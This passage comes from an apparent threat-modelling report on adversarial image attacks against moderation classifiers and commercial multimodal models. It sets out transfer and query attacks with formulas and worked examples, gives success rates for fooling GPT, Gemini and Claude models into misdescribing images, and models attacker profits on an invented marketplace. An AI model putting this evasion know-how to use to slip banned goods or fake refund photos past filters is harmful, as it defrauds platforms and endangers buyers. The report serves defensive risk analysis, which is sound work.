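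To measure the effect of a wrong guess, the researchers trained 72 classifiers on three simple tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They collected the photos through Bing or Google searches, used three architectures, and varied the balance between the two classes from 50:50 to 20:80. They then used seven calculated attacks to prepare images on each classifier and tried those images on all the classifiers for the same task. Including six simple edits for comparison, they ran nearly 13,000 tests.

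A wrong guess about architecture reduced success most visibly. Attacks worked much better when the two models shared an architecture, and most nearly failed when they did not. The best attack, which was designed for transfer, succeeded almost every time on photos of men and women in four of the eight cases. Success also fell when the two models' photos came from different sources, even though both sets showed the same kinds of thing and the team had checked them by hand.

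Imbalance between the classes in the training pictures made attacks easier in one direction than the other, which the researchers illustrate with the best attack on the task of telling men from women. When only a fifth of the training pictures came from one class, the attacker could easily pass off a picture from that class as the other, whichever substitute model was used, but the reverse was extremely difficult. A weapons filter may well have been trained on far fewer pictures of weapons than of harmless objects. If the finding carries over, the flick-knife seller should find it easier to evade that filter than the rival would to trigger a false alarm.

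Attacks also transferred best on men and women, where the classifiers were least accurate, and worst on bikes and motorbikes, where the classifiers were nearly perfect. Mao and colleagues found no such link when they compared services on the same task, and the most accurate service was not the most robust. These findings are compatible because the first compares categories and the second compares services. A company might expect more attacks to succeed in its hardest categories without expecting the vendor with the best accuracy figures to be the safest.

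Simple image edits outperformed attacks calculated on a substitute model in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the substitute and the target had different architectures. This is a strong result for edits that require no model, given that the calculated attacks could change a pixel by up to 30 percent of its range. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's design may therefore do as well by editing the image in a photo app.

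### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

In a multimodal model, the component that converts the picture is an encoder, a network that outputs lists of numbers representing the content. Several good encoders are public, and attackers use them as substitutes. They choose a goal image t, such as a photo of a vase, and alter the knife photo until the encoder g gives it similar numbers. The loss to reduce is

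L = 1 − cos(g(x′), g(t)),

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the attack transfers, a commercial model that nobody has consulted will describe the knife as a vase.

Two papers report high success rates with refinements of this idea. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which matches a coarse version of the goal image first and adds detail later. It compares each encoder's intermediate values as well as its final output. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, which covers parts of the picture with grey squares and has a model describe what remains. It then concentrates the changes where the description depends most on the picture. In the VISTA-Proxy version, an open model writes the descriptions,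 so the attacker never consults the commercial target.

Both teams changed each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 levels. To judge whether an attack had worked, they had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the target's description of the altered photo was to its description of the goal image.

| Target | Attack | Image pairs | Similarity required | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
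| GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | PRAF-Attack | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | VISTA-Proxy | 100 | At least 0.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VISTA-Proxy | 100 | At least 0.3 | 81% |
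| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA-Proxy | 100 | At least 0.3 | 64% |

Chance matches cannot explain the PRAF-Attack results, because Wang and colleagues ran an older attack on the same 1,000 pairs and it failed on every pair against all six models. Attacks have also improved quickly. The best of the seven earlier attacks they tried reached 38.3 percent against GPT-5.4. Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. GPT-5.4 was harder to fool than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 was slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6.

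Someone with the skills and a graphics processor can prepare an attack image in minutes. PRAF-Attack took about 109 seconds per image. VISTA-Proxy took a little over six minutes, or about half that with an early stopping rule.

Success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested smaller budgets with a second version of VISTA, which, unlike the first, queries the target. At 16 levels it succeeded on 97 percent of images against GPT-5 and 70 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 8 levels the rates were 82 and 5 percent, and at 4 levels they were 26 and 1 percent. These lower rates should reassure a defender only slightly, because the seller is not limited to a small budget and a slight grain over the picture would not put off many buyers.

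### How much of the description has to change

The success rates also depend on how much similarity the researchers required. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the same subject with details missing or a different perspective. When they raised the requirement to 0.7, PRAF-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8 to 31.8 percent, and at 0.9 to 3 percent. Against GPT-4o, the rate was still 73.7 percent at 0.7 and 20.6 percent at 0.9.

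VISTA's requirement of 0.3 is much looser. Raising it to 0.5 cut the success rate of the version that consults the target from 97 to 69 percent against GPT-5 and from 70 to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. To defend the looser standard, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people review 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without seeing the scores. The reviewers judged 77.7 percent successful, compared with 79.3 percent for the automatic judge. This is good evidence that people would call the descriptions broadly right for the goal image, but the descriptions often miss its details. GPT-5's descriptions matched at least one of three keywords for the goal image in 88 percent of cases and all three in only 19 percent.

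Both teams tested an earlier method, M-Attack. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.2 percent against Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite using a looser standard for success. Differences in the exact model, the pictures, the prompt or the way each team ran the attack could explain the gap. It is much wider than the margin of error for 100 images, so an analyst building a threat model should not treat a rate from either paper as a property of the target.

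Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's images by hand through the three companies' web pages. They report 92 percent success, compared with an average of 79.3 percent through the APIs, and don't explain the difference. They may have picked images that had already worked. The test does show that such images can still work after whatever processing those websites apply.

### Would the marketplace decide differently?

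Both teams asked models for general descriptions, not for a decision to approve or reject an image. A marketplace would ask something narrower, such as whether the photo shows a weapon. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that four wordings of their request changed the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, but all four asked what was in the picture. A direct question about weapons might lead a model to report a knife that it would leave out of a short summary.

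The published rates could be too high or too low for the seller of the flick knife, who only needs the knife to disappear from the answer. Wang and colleagues instructed their judge to give a high score even if one description contained extra information, as long as it didn't contradict the other. "A vase beside a knife" could therefore count as a success, though the marketplace would reject the listing. "A metal ornament on a table" would fail the test because it doesn't mention a vase, but the listing would go up.

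The rates apply better to the rival's stock photo, because the researchers tested attacks that add something of the attacker's choosing. The rival needs this kind of attack to make the model report a weapon in a picture of a lamp. An answer that includes both the lamp and a weapon would be enough to get the listing rejected.

Both papers start with photos from a collection assembled for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and neither reports separate results for explicit or violent pictures. The success rates therefore don't show how easily an attacker could hide such content, which companies have more reason to train their models to notice. Neither team tested OpenAI's moderation service, which builds on GPT-4o. The service is worth testing separately because PRAF-Attack fooled GPT-4o more often than it fooled any other commercial model.

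Compressing the picture before the model received it would also weaken the attack. When Wang and colleagues compressed their images as JPEG files, PRAF-Attack's average success against four open models fell from 88.6 to 70.1 percent. The attack also tended to fail when the goal image contained dense text or the original had strong black-and-white patterns. Dense text would be a problem for a fraudster who wanted a model to read different details on a printed document.

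### When the attacker already has part of the model

Suppose the marketplace builds its own weapons filter by training a small private classifier, h, on top of a public encoder, g, which converts pixels into a numerical representation of the image's content. For an uploaded image x, the service computes h(g(x)). An attacker who makes g(x′) nearly equal to g(t), where t is a photo of a vase, will usually get the same answer as for the vase. This works even if the marketplace keeps h and its training pictures secret, because the attacker has g and can calculate its exact gradients.

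The advantage shrinks if the marketplace retrains the encoder, because the public copy then no longer matches the target. It is uncertain how much a related model still helps. Wang and colleagues added two public encoders to the substitutes in M-Attack, one of them from a small model in the open InternVL family. The success rate against the largest InternVL model rose by 23 percentage points, about twice the gain against most unrelated models. But against another InternVL model it rose by only 7.5 points, the smallest gain of all. They added both encoders at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the change came from family resemblance and how much from the other encoder.

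An attacker can learn even more about a model that runs on the user's own device. Google's Chrome browser includes an image classifier for phishing pages, so anyone who installs the browser can obtain the model file. A phisher who extracts the classifier can use the exact model to calculate changes to a page's appearance and test each version without sending Google any queries it could record. Encrypting the file would delay extraction, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it.

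The marketplace would face the same problem if its phone app checked photos before upload to save server costs. The app could still quickly warn honest sellers about a prohibited item. But if the server ran the same model, an image that the attacker had perfected against the app would almost certainly pass both checks, unless differences in resizing or compression interfered. If the server used a different architecture trained on different pictures, the attacker would have to rely on a transfer attack again.

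## Attacks that learn from the service's replies

A transfer attack can fail when the substitute and the target respond differently to an image, and the attacker finds out only after uploading it. In a query attack, the attacker avoids this problem by learning from the target's replies. If the replies include scores, the attacker can estimate how each pixel affects them. If they give only a label or decision, the attacker can still search for the point where it changes.

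Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai's service that needed no queries, but only 18 percent of its images received the attackers' chosen wrong label. The query attacks by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded far more often, though the comparison is rough because they targeted a research model.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let F(x) be the score the attacker wants to lower. The attacker picks a random direction w, which assigns a change to every pixel value, and sends two copies of the picture. One copy moves a small distance s along w, and the other moves the same distance the opposite way. After n such pairs, the estimated gradient is

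G = (1 / 2ns) · Σ [F(x + s·wᵢ) − F(x − s·wᵢ)] · wᵢ.

The attacker weights each direction in proportion to how much the score rose along it. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the hidden target computed its violence score as 0.44 + 0.003u + 0.001v, with u = 120 and v = 60. An attacker who doesn't know this formula could send two pairs of pictures with s = 2.

| Direction | Score one way | Score the other way | Rise per level | Weighted direction |
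|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.004 | (0.004, 0.004) |
| Raise u, lower v | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.002 | (0.002, −0.002) |

The average of the weighted directions is (0.003, 0.001), which is the target's exact gradient. The substitute model had led the attacker to raise v, but these replies show that v should go down. With the same budget of 16, the attacker now sends u = 104 and v = 44. The score falls to 0.796, a drop twice as large as the transfer attack's.

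Two pairs are enough here because the picture has only two pixels and the target is linear. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, estimating a single gradient by measuring each value separately would take 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues could usually complete a whole attack with a small fraction of that number because they used random directions, which change all the pixels at once.

Their estimates were crude, but an attacker who moves every pixel by the same amount needs only the sign of each gradient value, and some of the signs can be wrong. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the correct signs for the largest 20 to 30 percent of gradient values can give success rates above 70 percent.

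The four scores in the table span only 0.016, so a service that returned words such as LIKELY instead of numbers would probably hide the differences the method needs.

### Following the boundary without scores

Now suppose the site rejects anything that scores above 0.8 and tells the seller only whether it accepted the picture. The seller can start with a very dark picture that passes and make it more like the original.

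| Upload | u | v | Hidden score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark starting picture | 40 | 20 | 0.580 | Accepted |
| Halfway to the original | 80 | 40 | 0.720 | Accepted |
| Halfway again | 100 | 50 | 0.790 | Accepted |
| Halfway again | 110 | 55 | 0.825 | Rejected |
| Back to the third picture, with u raised | 104 | 50 | 0.802 | Rejected |
| The same, with v lowered | 104 | 44 | 0.796 | Accepted |

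The third picture differs from the original by as much as 20 levels, and the last by only 16. The seller found the boundary between accepted and rejected pictures by halving the distance, then used the last two uploads to move along it to a point closer to the original. Ilyas and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, in similar terms. It starts from an image that already gets the desired answer and alternates between steps along the boundary and steps towards the original.

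Ilyas and colleagues found another way to attack without scores. They sent slightly noisy copies of a picture and counted how many kept the desired label. A picture that keeps its label in nine copies out of ten is probably farther from the boundary than one that keeps it in six. The share of copies that keep the label can replace the missing score in the gradient formula, but each measurement takes many queries. This helps explain why their label-only attack needed so many more queries than the attacks that used scores.

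### The early attacks on Google Cloud Vision

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported what they called the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. They began with a photo of a dog and gradually altered it to resemble a photo of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels Google returned. The finished image looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the skiing photo's by more than a tenth of the full range, or about 25 levels. Google's top label was "Dog", with a score of 91 percent. "Snow" scored 84 percent, but none of the nine labels shown mentioned skiing.

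The team published one such image and did not say how many queries it took. This single example shows that the attack was possible on a live service in 2018, but not how often it would succeed. Google may also have changed its model in the eight years since.

An earlier draft of the work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), describes an attack on the same service that is closer to what the flick-knife seller needs. The researchers lowered the highest score of any label that meant something like "gun", instead of adding a chosen label. If a service returns "gun" at 0.9 and "rifle" at 0.8, removing only the "gun" label still leaves a weapon label at 0.8. An attacker who targets whichever score is highest has to lower the scores of all the related labels.

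The draft also shows that an image takes more queries to make if it has to survive further changes. The researchers made ten images that still fooled a research model after rotations of up to 30 degrees, and these took an average of 3.78 million queries. A marketplace that resizes and recompresses uploads makes much milder changes, so this is an extreme case.

### Four commercial services in 2026

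Liu and colleagues developed a label-only attack that needs far fewer queries. It doesn't start from a picture that already passes. It picks a direction d that raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, and measures how far the picture has to move before the label changes:

distance(d) = the smallest t > 0 such that f(x + t·d) ≠ y.

Each entry of d is +1 or −1, and y is the correct label. In the two-pixel example, lowering both values reaches the 0.8 threshold after 15 levels, while lowering u and raising v takes 30. An attacker who started in the worse direction could flip the sign for v, see that the distance had halved, and keep the change. On a real photo, the attack flips the signs of groups of pixels together.

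An attacker who starts in a good direction avoids most of the work. Liu and colleagues derive a starting direction from the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. On a research network, this direction changed the label after moving the pixels by an average of 7.8 percent of their range, compared with at least 31 percent for the starting points that older attacks use.

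The researchers then attacked the general labelling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, trying to get any wrong label. A budget of 0.05 lets each pixel value change by up to 5 percent of its range, or about 13 levels, and 0.1 allows about 25. The last column gives results for ADBA, the strongest earlier attack of this kind.

| Service | Success at 0.05 | Median queries | Success at 0.1 | Median queries | ADBA's success at 0.05 |
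|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% | 23 | 100% | 16 | 83% |
| Google | 100% | 21 | 100% | 15 | 53% |
| Tencent | 75% | 23 | 97% | 17 | 33% |
| Baidu | 90% | 21 | 99% | 16 | 65% |

These figures are for the version of the attack that tunes itself to each target. For another version, the researchers used the setting that had worked best on average, which an outsider could not know beforehand.

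The sample for the commercial services was probably small. The study generally uses 200 images, and its laboratory success rates often end in half a percent, as expected when each image counts for half a percent. The rates for the commercial services are all whole numbers, so the researchers may have used 100 images there or rounded the results. If they used 100, a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of about 97 percent.

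The average query counts cover only successful attacks, so a low query limit lowers them by excluding attacks that would have succeeded later. In the laboratory, ADBA's successful attacks averaged 32 queries with a limit of 50 and 163 with a limit of 1,000. Its averages on Google, Tencent and Baidu were 26 to 28, which suggests a limit of a few dozen. The limit has little effect on the new attack's average on Google, where the attack succeeded on every image. On Tencent, it failed on a quarter of the images at the smaller budget, and might have succeeded on some of them with more queries.

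### How laboratory tests flatter an attack

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) argue in *Distributed Black-box Attack* that several well-known attacks succeeded partly because the test software gave the attacker access that no uploader has.

Suppose a service shrinks each uploaded picture by replacing every four neighbouring pixels with their average. If an uploader changes four such pixels by +13, −13, +13 and −13, the changes cancel out and have no effect on what the model receives. A researcher who shrinks the picture before altering it can change the resulting pixel by 13, and the model receives the whole change.

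Shrinking the image first also makes the search easier because it leaves fewer values to search over. A colour photo of 1,600 by 900 pixels has 4.32 million values, about 29 times as many as one of 224 by 224, a common input size for research models.

Attacks also gain an unfair advantage when researchers feed altered pixel values into the model without first saving them as an image file. A JPEG or PNG file normally stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the two copies in a gradient pair differ by less than half a level, rounding can make them identical, and the attacker learns nothing from comparing their scores. JPEG compression removes more of the fine detail, which may include part of a finished attack.

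To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built their own cloud service, DeepAPI, which runs well-known public models but accepts images as a commercial service would. They allowed up to 1,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.05. Two of their three attacks did much worse on DeepAPI than on a local model. The third, SimBA, a simple method that changes randomly chosen pixels one at a time, did badly on both and usually used up all 1,000 queries.

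### Can both results be right?

The 2026 study reports near-certain success after about 20 queries, while Wu and colleagues report frequent failure after 1,000, even though both studies allowed the same change per pixel. A lack of information cannot explain the poorer results of Wu and colleagues, because their attacks used scores and the 2026 attack did not.

Part of the gap comes from a better attack, since the new method raised the success rate on Google's service from ADBA's 53 percent to 100 percent. The new method also tends to move neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Averaging and compression should remove less of this pattern than they would of fine noise, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

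The test conditions probably explain much of the rest. Against a standard research network, ADBA succeeded on 22.5 percent of images within 50 queries, and the new attack succeeded on 55 percent. If the limit on Google was similar, both attacks did far better on the commercial service than in the laboratory, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. The new attack's better design cannot explain that difference, because the older ADBA also did better on Google.

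The most likely reason is how these services label pictures. In Google's reply to the altered skiing photo, "Dog" scored 91 percent and "Dog Like Mammal" 87 percent. A small change to the image could reverse their order, and a test that counts any new top label as a success would count this one, even though the answer would mean the same. DeepAPI's models choose from a fixed list of 1,000 categories that overlap less in this way. Liu and colleagues define success as a top label that differs from the correct one, so their rates may include changes between labels with the same meaning unless they grouped similar labels.

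Image size could also matter. The main laboratory tests used pictures only 224 pixels square. If the same files went to the commercial services, the attack had to survive little or no shrinking. That would still be a realistic test, since a real uploader may also send a small picture, but a marketplace that requires large photos would be harder to attack. Running the 2026 attack on DeepAPI with full-size photos would settle much of the disagreement.

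Wu and colleagues are right that laboratory success rates can overstate the danger, but they tested older methods, so their results don't show that cloud services are safe from newer ones. A threat model should assume that a specialist can change a general labelling service's top label within a few dozen queries. The evidence that an attacker can get past a content filter is much weaker, because the attacker has to push every prohibited category below its threshold, and none of the 2026 figures measures that.

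### What the queries cost

The table assumes that requests are sent one after another, that each reply takes half a second to two seconds, and that 1,000 requests cost $1, a round figure within the range of Google's prices.

| Attack | Queries per image | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label from Google, no scores, 2026 | About 20 | 2 cents | 10 to 40 seconds |
| The limit in the DeepAPI tests | 1,000 | $1 | 8 to 33 minutes |
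| A chosen wrong label, all scores, 2018 | 11,550 | $12 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours |
| A chosen wrong label, one score, 2018 | 49,624 | $50 | 7 to 28 hours |
| A chosen wrong label, no scores, 2018 | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 16 to 63 days |

Price would deter hardly anyone from the attacks in the first three rows. Time is a bigger obstacle, but attackers can reduce it by sending several queries at once. When Wu and colleagues sent 20 queries together, the average time per query fell from 447 to 56 milliseconds on Google, but only from 1.7 to 1.1 seconds on Imagga. At those speeds, 1,000 queries would take about a minute on Google and 18 minutes on Imagga, if the rate limits allowed it.

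The pairs in a gradient estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them all together. An attacker halving the distance to a boundary has to wait for each reply before choosing the next picture, but can avoid the delay by working on many pictures in parallel. Wu and colleagues redesigned their attacks to send queries together and cut the total time by a factor of about five.

The marketplace itself may take much longer to reply. If it removes a listing six hours after the upload, 20 uploads made one after another would take five days, so even the 2026 attack would be slow there.

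### When a rejected upload costs more

All these counts give every query equal weight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is the wrong measure for systems that screen for prohibited material, because an attacker whose upload is flagged may lose an account as well as a request.

Counting flagged queries separately can change which attack looks best. Suppose the site with the 0.8 threshold also showed the seller its scores. The gradient attack in the two-pixel example would then need five uploads, four for the estimate and one for the finished picture, while the boundary attack needed six. But the site would flag all four pictures in the gradient estimate, because they score above 0.8, and it flagged only two in the boundary attack. If each flag closes an account, the gradient attack uses up four accounts and the boundary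 attack uses up two.

The same trade-off arises within a boundary attack. Suppose the attacker has a series of pictures running from one the site accepts to the original, which it rejects, and the boundary could lie in any of 64 places along the series. Halving the remaining range with each query finds the boundary in six queries, of which the site flags three on average. Moving one step at a time from the accepted end until the first rejection takes about 32 queries on average but causes at most one flag.

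If a request costs a tenth of a cent and a lost account costs $1, a search by halving costs about $3.01 and a step-by-step search about $1.03. The step-by-step search is slower, but it is cheaper when a flag costs more than about 1.3 cents. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks along these lines. Their versions caused fewer flags but often needed many more queries in total. A service that compares new images with earlier ones may also notice a long series of near-identical uploads.

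Flags matter much less when the attacker queries the vendor instead of the marketplace. Companies buy a moderation service to check pictures that may be prohibited, so a high score alone is weak evidence of the customer's intentions. A seller who knows which vendor the marketplace uses could develop the picture on the vendor's service and risk a marketplace account only when uploading the finished version. If the marketplace runs its own model, the seller has to risk an account with every query that might be flagged.

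## Ranking the scenarios: a worked example

A seller has reason to risk accounts on an attack only if a published listing earns more than the accounts cost. According to Grosse and colleagues, attackers act when the benefit exceeds the cost, and companies pay for a defence when it costs less than the loss they expect without it. Marketplaces seldom publish the numbers needed for these comparisons, so this example uses an invented marketplace. All numbers about its users, attackers and losses are also invented unless credited to a source.

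### The invented marketplace

The site receives a million listing photos a month. It rents its recognition model from a vendor that sells the same model to anyone who opens an account, but the site sets its own thresholds. Sellers learn only whether the site accepted or removed a listing, and the site closes their account after repeated violations. A second model examines the photos that buyers send with refund claims. If it finds damage, the site automatically pays claims under $50.

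| Scenario | Objective | Knowledge | Permitted changes | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | Sell a banned flick knife | The rules and earlier rejections | Anything that leaves the knife recognisable | A banned sale, and in rare cases an injury |
| Transfer attack | The same | The general type of model | Calculated pixel changes | The same |
| Query attack | The same | Replies to earlier uploads, and perhaps the vendor's name | Calculated pixel changes | The same |
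| Induced false alarm | Get a competitor's lamp removed | The banned categories | A stock photo that still looks like a lamp | An honest seller loses trade |
| False refund photo | Recover the price and keep the goods | The refund rules | Any believable picture of damage | The site loses the refund |

### What an attacker earns per image

The attacker's expected profit per image is

pV − (k + qc + dA).

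Here p is the chance of success and V is the value of a success. The attacker spends k preparing the image and c on each of q queries, and has a chance d of losing an account that costs A to replace.

For the seller who edits a photo of the knife in an app, suppose p = 0.3, V = $20, k = $0.05, q = 0, d = 0.4 and A = $5. The expected profit is 0.3 × $20 − ($0.05 + 0.4 × $5), or $3.95. This p is at the low end of the 30 to 46 percent that Alecci and colleagues measured for one edit on three services. The seller makes money on average even though seven uploads in ten fail. Starling Bank's fraud risk chief similarly says in Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) that a refund fraudster needs only an occasional win.

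A specialist could instead perfect the picture through 1,000 trial uploads to the marketplace. If these use up 60 accounts at $5 each, the trials cost $300, or 30 cents each. Even with p = 0.9 and d = 0.1 for the finished picture, the specialist loses $282.55 on a $20 sale.

But the vendor sells the same model openly, and 1,000 queries to it might cost $1, the low end of the $1 to $1.50 range that *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) gives for Clarifai, Google and Microsoft. With the same p and d, the profit becomes 0.9 × $20 − ($0.05 + $1 + 0.1 × $5), or $16.45.

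| Scenario (invented inputs, A = $5) | p | V | k | qc | d | Profit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack practised on the vendor's copy | 0.9 | $20 | $0.05 | $1 | 0.1 | $16.45 |
| False refund photo | 0.5 | $20 | $0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | $8.95 |
| Ordinary edits | 0.3 | $20 | $0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | $3.95 |
| Transfer attack | 0.25 | $20 | $0.50 | 0 | 0.4 | $2.50 |
| Induced false alarm | 0.05 | $8 | $2 | 0 | 0.02 | −$1.70 |
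| Query attack on the marketplace itself | 0.9 | $20 | $0.05 | $300 | 0.1 | −$282.55 |

In *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, 肖 (2026) reports a real case similar to the $20 refund. A man in Hunan, China, used AI to fake photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds and resold the good fruit. He did this on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, or about 160 yuan (a little over $20) each, and a court convicted him of fraud.

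The rival does badly because the competitor probably won't choose the prepared stock photo. If the rival falsely reported the lamp instead, with p = 0.1, k = $0.05 and d = 0.05, it would earn 50 cents.

### How realistic is the loss of 60 accounts?

Debenedetti and colleagues calculate attack costs in much the same way. They multiply the total number of queries by a base price, then add the number of flagged queries multiplied by a higher price. They tested two attacks on a commercial detector of explicit images. For a typical image, the detector flagged 172 of the original attack's 225 queries and 79 of their redesigned version's 311.

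Meta restricts a user from posting for a day after seven violations. Assuming seven flags per account, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the original attack would need 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $125 and $60, so both attacks would lose money on a $20 sale. At seven flags per account, the invented figure of 60 accounts corresponds to 420 flags in 1,000 uploads. That share is somewhat lower than the half or more that the researchers found for existing attacks.

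The estimates of 25 and 12 may be too high, because a one-day restriction doesn't close an account and a patient attacker can wait it out. But Eykholt and colleagues argue that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, who could then block the remaining accounts together.

Unflagged queries also cost money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some attacks designed to avoid flags make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At a tenth of a cent each, a million queries would cost $1,000, far more than the accounts they save would cost.

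### Which numbers change the ranking

The price of an account matters most for the query attack on the marketplace. Opening an account often requires a code sent by text message, and vendors with large stocks of phone numbers sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan but $0.26 in the United States, and the worldwide average for an Amazon account was $0.12.

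| Profit per image (other inputs unchanged) | A = $5 | A = $0.26 | A = $0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack practised on the vendor's copy | $16.45 | $16.92 | $16.94 |
| False refund photo | $8.95 | $9.90 | $9.93 |
| Ordinary edits | $3.95 | $5.85 | $5.90 |
| Transfer attack | $2.50 | $4.40 | $4.45 |
| Induced false alarm | −$1.70 | −$1.61 | −$1.60 |
| Query attack on the marketplace itself | −$282.55 | $2.32 | $10.74 |

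The query attack on the marketplace becomes profitable when accounts cost less than about 30 cents each, and overtakes ordinary edits below about 20 cents. At the Amazon price it moves from last place to second. These prices are minimums because they cover only the phone check, and a marketplace may also ask sellers for a bank account or an identity document. Some verifications also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent.

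The practised attack ranks first at every account price, but it depends on the marketplace using the model that the specialist practised on. If every failed upload closes an account, so that d = 1 − p, the profit is 25p − 6.05 dollars. This falls to the profit from ordinary edits at p = 0.40 and to zero at p = 0.24. The marketplace's model would have to differ a great deal from the vendor's copy for p to fall that low.

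The formula also leaves out the cost of learning to run the attack. If the software takes $5,000 of skilled work to build, the specialist needs 304 images to recover the money and 400 to do better than with ordinary edits. A casual seller would never use that many. The largest Tieba campaign used 1,325, but its organisers relied on visible edits. Perhaps those edits worked more than 30 percent of the time, or nobody involved had the skills to build the software. A specialist who sold finished software to many sellers would spare them all that work.

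Transfer attacks would rank above ordinary edits if their success rate were just over 32 percent instead of 25 percent. Published rates differ by more than that, so an analyst should treat the order of the two as unknown.

The profit from refund fraud depends on what the buyer does with the goods. Someone who pays $20 for fruit and resells it for $14 loses $6 on every order, whether or not the claim succeeds. That lowers the profit from $8.95 to $2.95, below the profit from ordinary edits. The risk of prosecution could matter as much. A one-in-1,000 chance of a penalty that the fraudster values at $5,000 lowers the expected profit by another $5 per claim.

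Expensive goods change the result in the other direction. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a customer who sent a linen company apparently AI-generated photos of torn sheets. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call, and the customer never replied. The company sells duvet sets for $489. At the invented cost of $1.05 per claim, a fraudster who wanted to keep a set would break even if about one claim in 465 succeeded. A check that stops nine claims in ten would still leave the attack profitable, although most fraudsters might prefer a shop that is easier to defraud.

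The rival's false alarm pays only if V exceeds $42, which is unlikely when an appeal restores the lamp within a day. If one rejection suspended the competitor's whole shop for a week, V might be $300, and the rival would earn $12.90 per attempt on average.

### What the marketplace loses

The expected harm to the marketplace from each attack is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success.

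| Scenario (all figures invented) | Attempts per month | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund photo | 1,500 | 0.5 | $25 | $18,750 |
| Ordinary edits | 1,900 | 0.3 | $15 | $8,550 |
| Query attack practised on the vendor's copy | 80 | 0.9 | $15 | $1,080 |
| Transfer attack | 20 | 0.25 | $15 | $75 |
| Induced false alarm | 30 | 0.05 | $40 | $60 |
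| Query attack on the marketplace itself | 0 | 0.9 | $15 | $0 |

The most profitable attack accounts for less than 4 percent of the expected harm because few people can carry it out. Refund photos account for about two-thirds, and they usually involve no error by the recognition model.

Profit still helps predict where attempts will grow. If half of the 1,900 sellers who make ordinary edits obtained software for the practised attack, the group's average success rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the harm it causes would double to $17,100.

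The $15 covers routine costs, such as removing a listing and answering complaints, but not the harm done if a child buys a knife and hurts somebody. By the table's figures, 647 prohibited listings get through each month. If one in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, the site should expect about 0.78 injuries a year, which means a 54 percent chance of at least one.

Adding these injuries to the average would either hide them or make them outweigh everything else, depending on the dollar value assigned to each. At $100,000 per injury, they would add $6,470 a month, less than the routine harm from ordinary edits. At $1 million, they would add $64,700, more than twice the total for the whole table. A few months of records are not enough to measure a rate of one in 10,000, so the total would mostly reflect guesses about the injury rate and the dollar value. The threat model should list severe outcomes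 separately, with the scenarios that could cause them and the number per year that the company is prepared to accept.

The profit formula is also a poor guide to some severe harms. A person who posts an intimate picture of a former partner isn't trying to make money and may be willing to lose several accounts.

### The case against building a robust model

A company could respond to all the evasion scenarios by replacing its recognition model with a robust one, which outsiders cannot reliably force into the answer they want. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't do this. Training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

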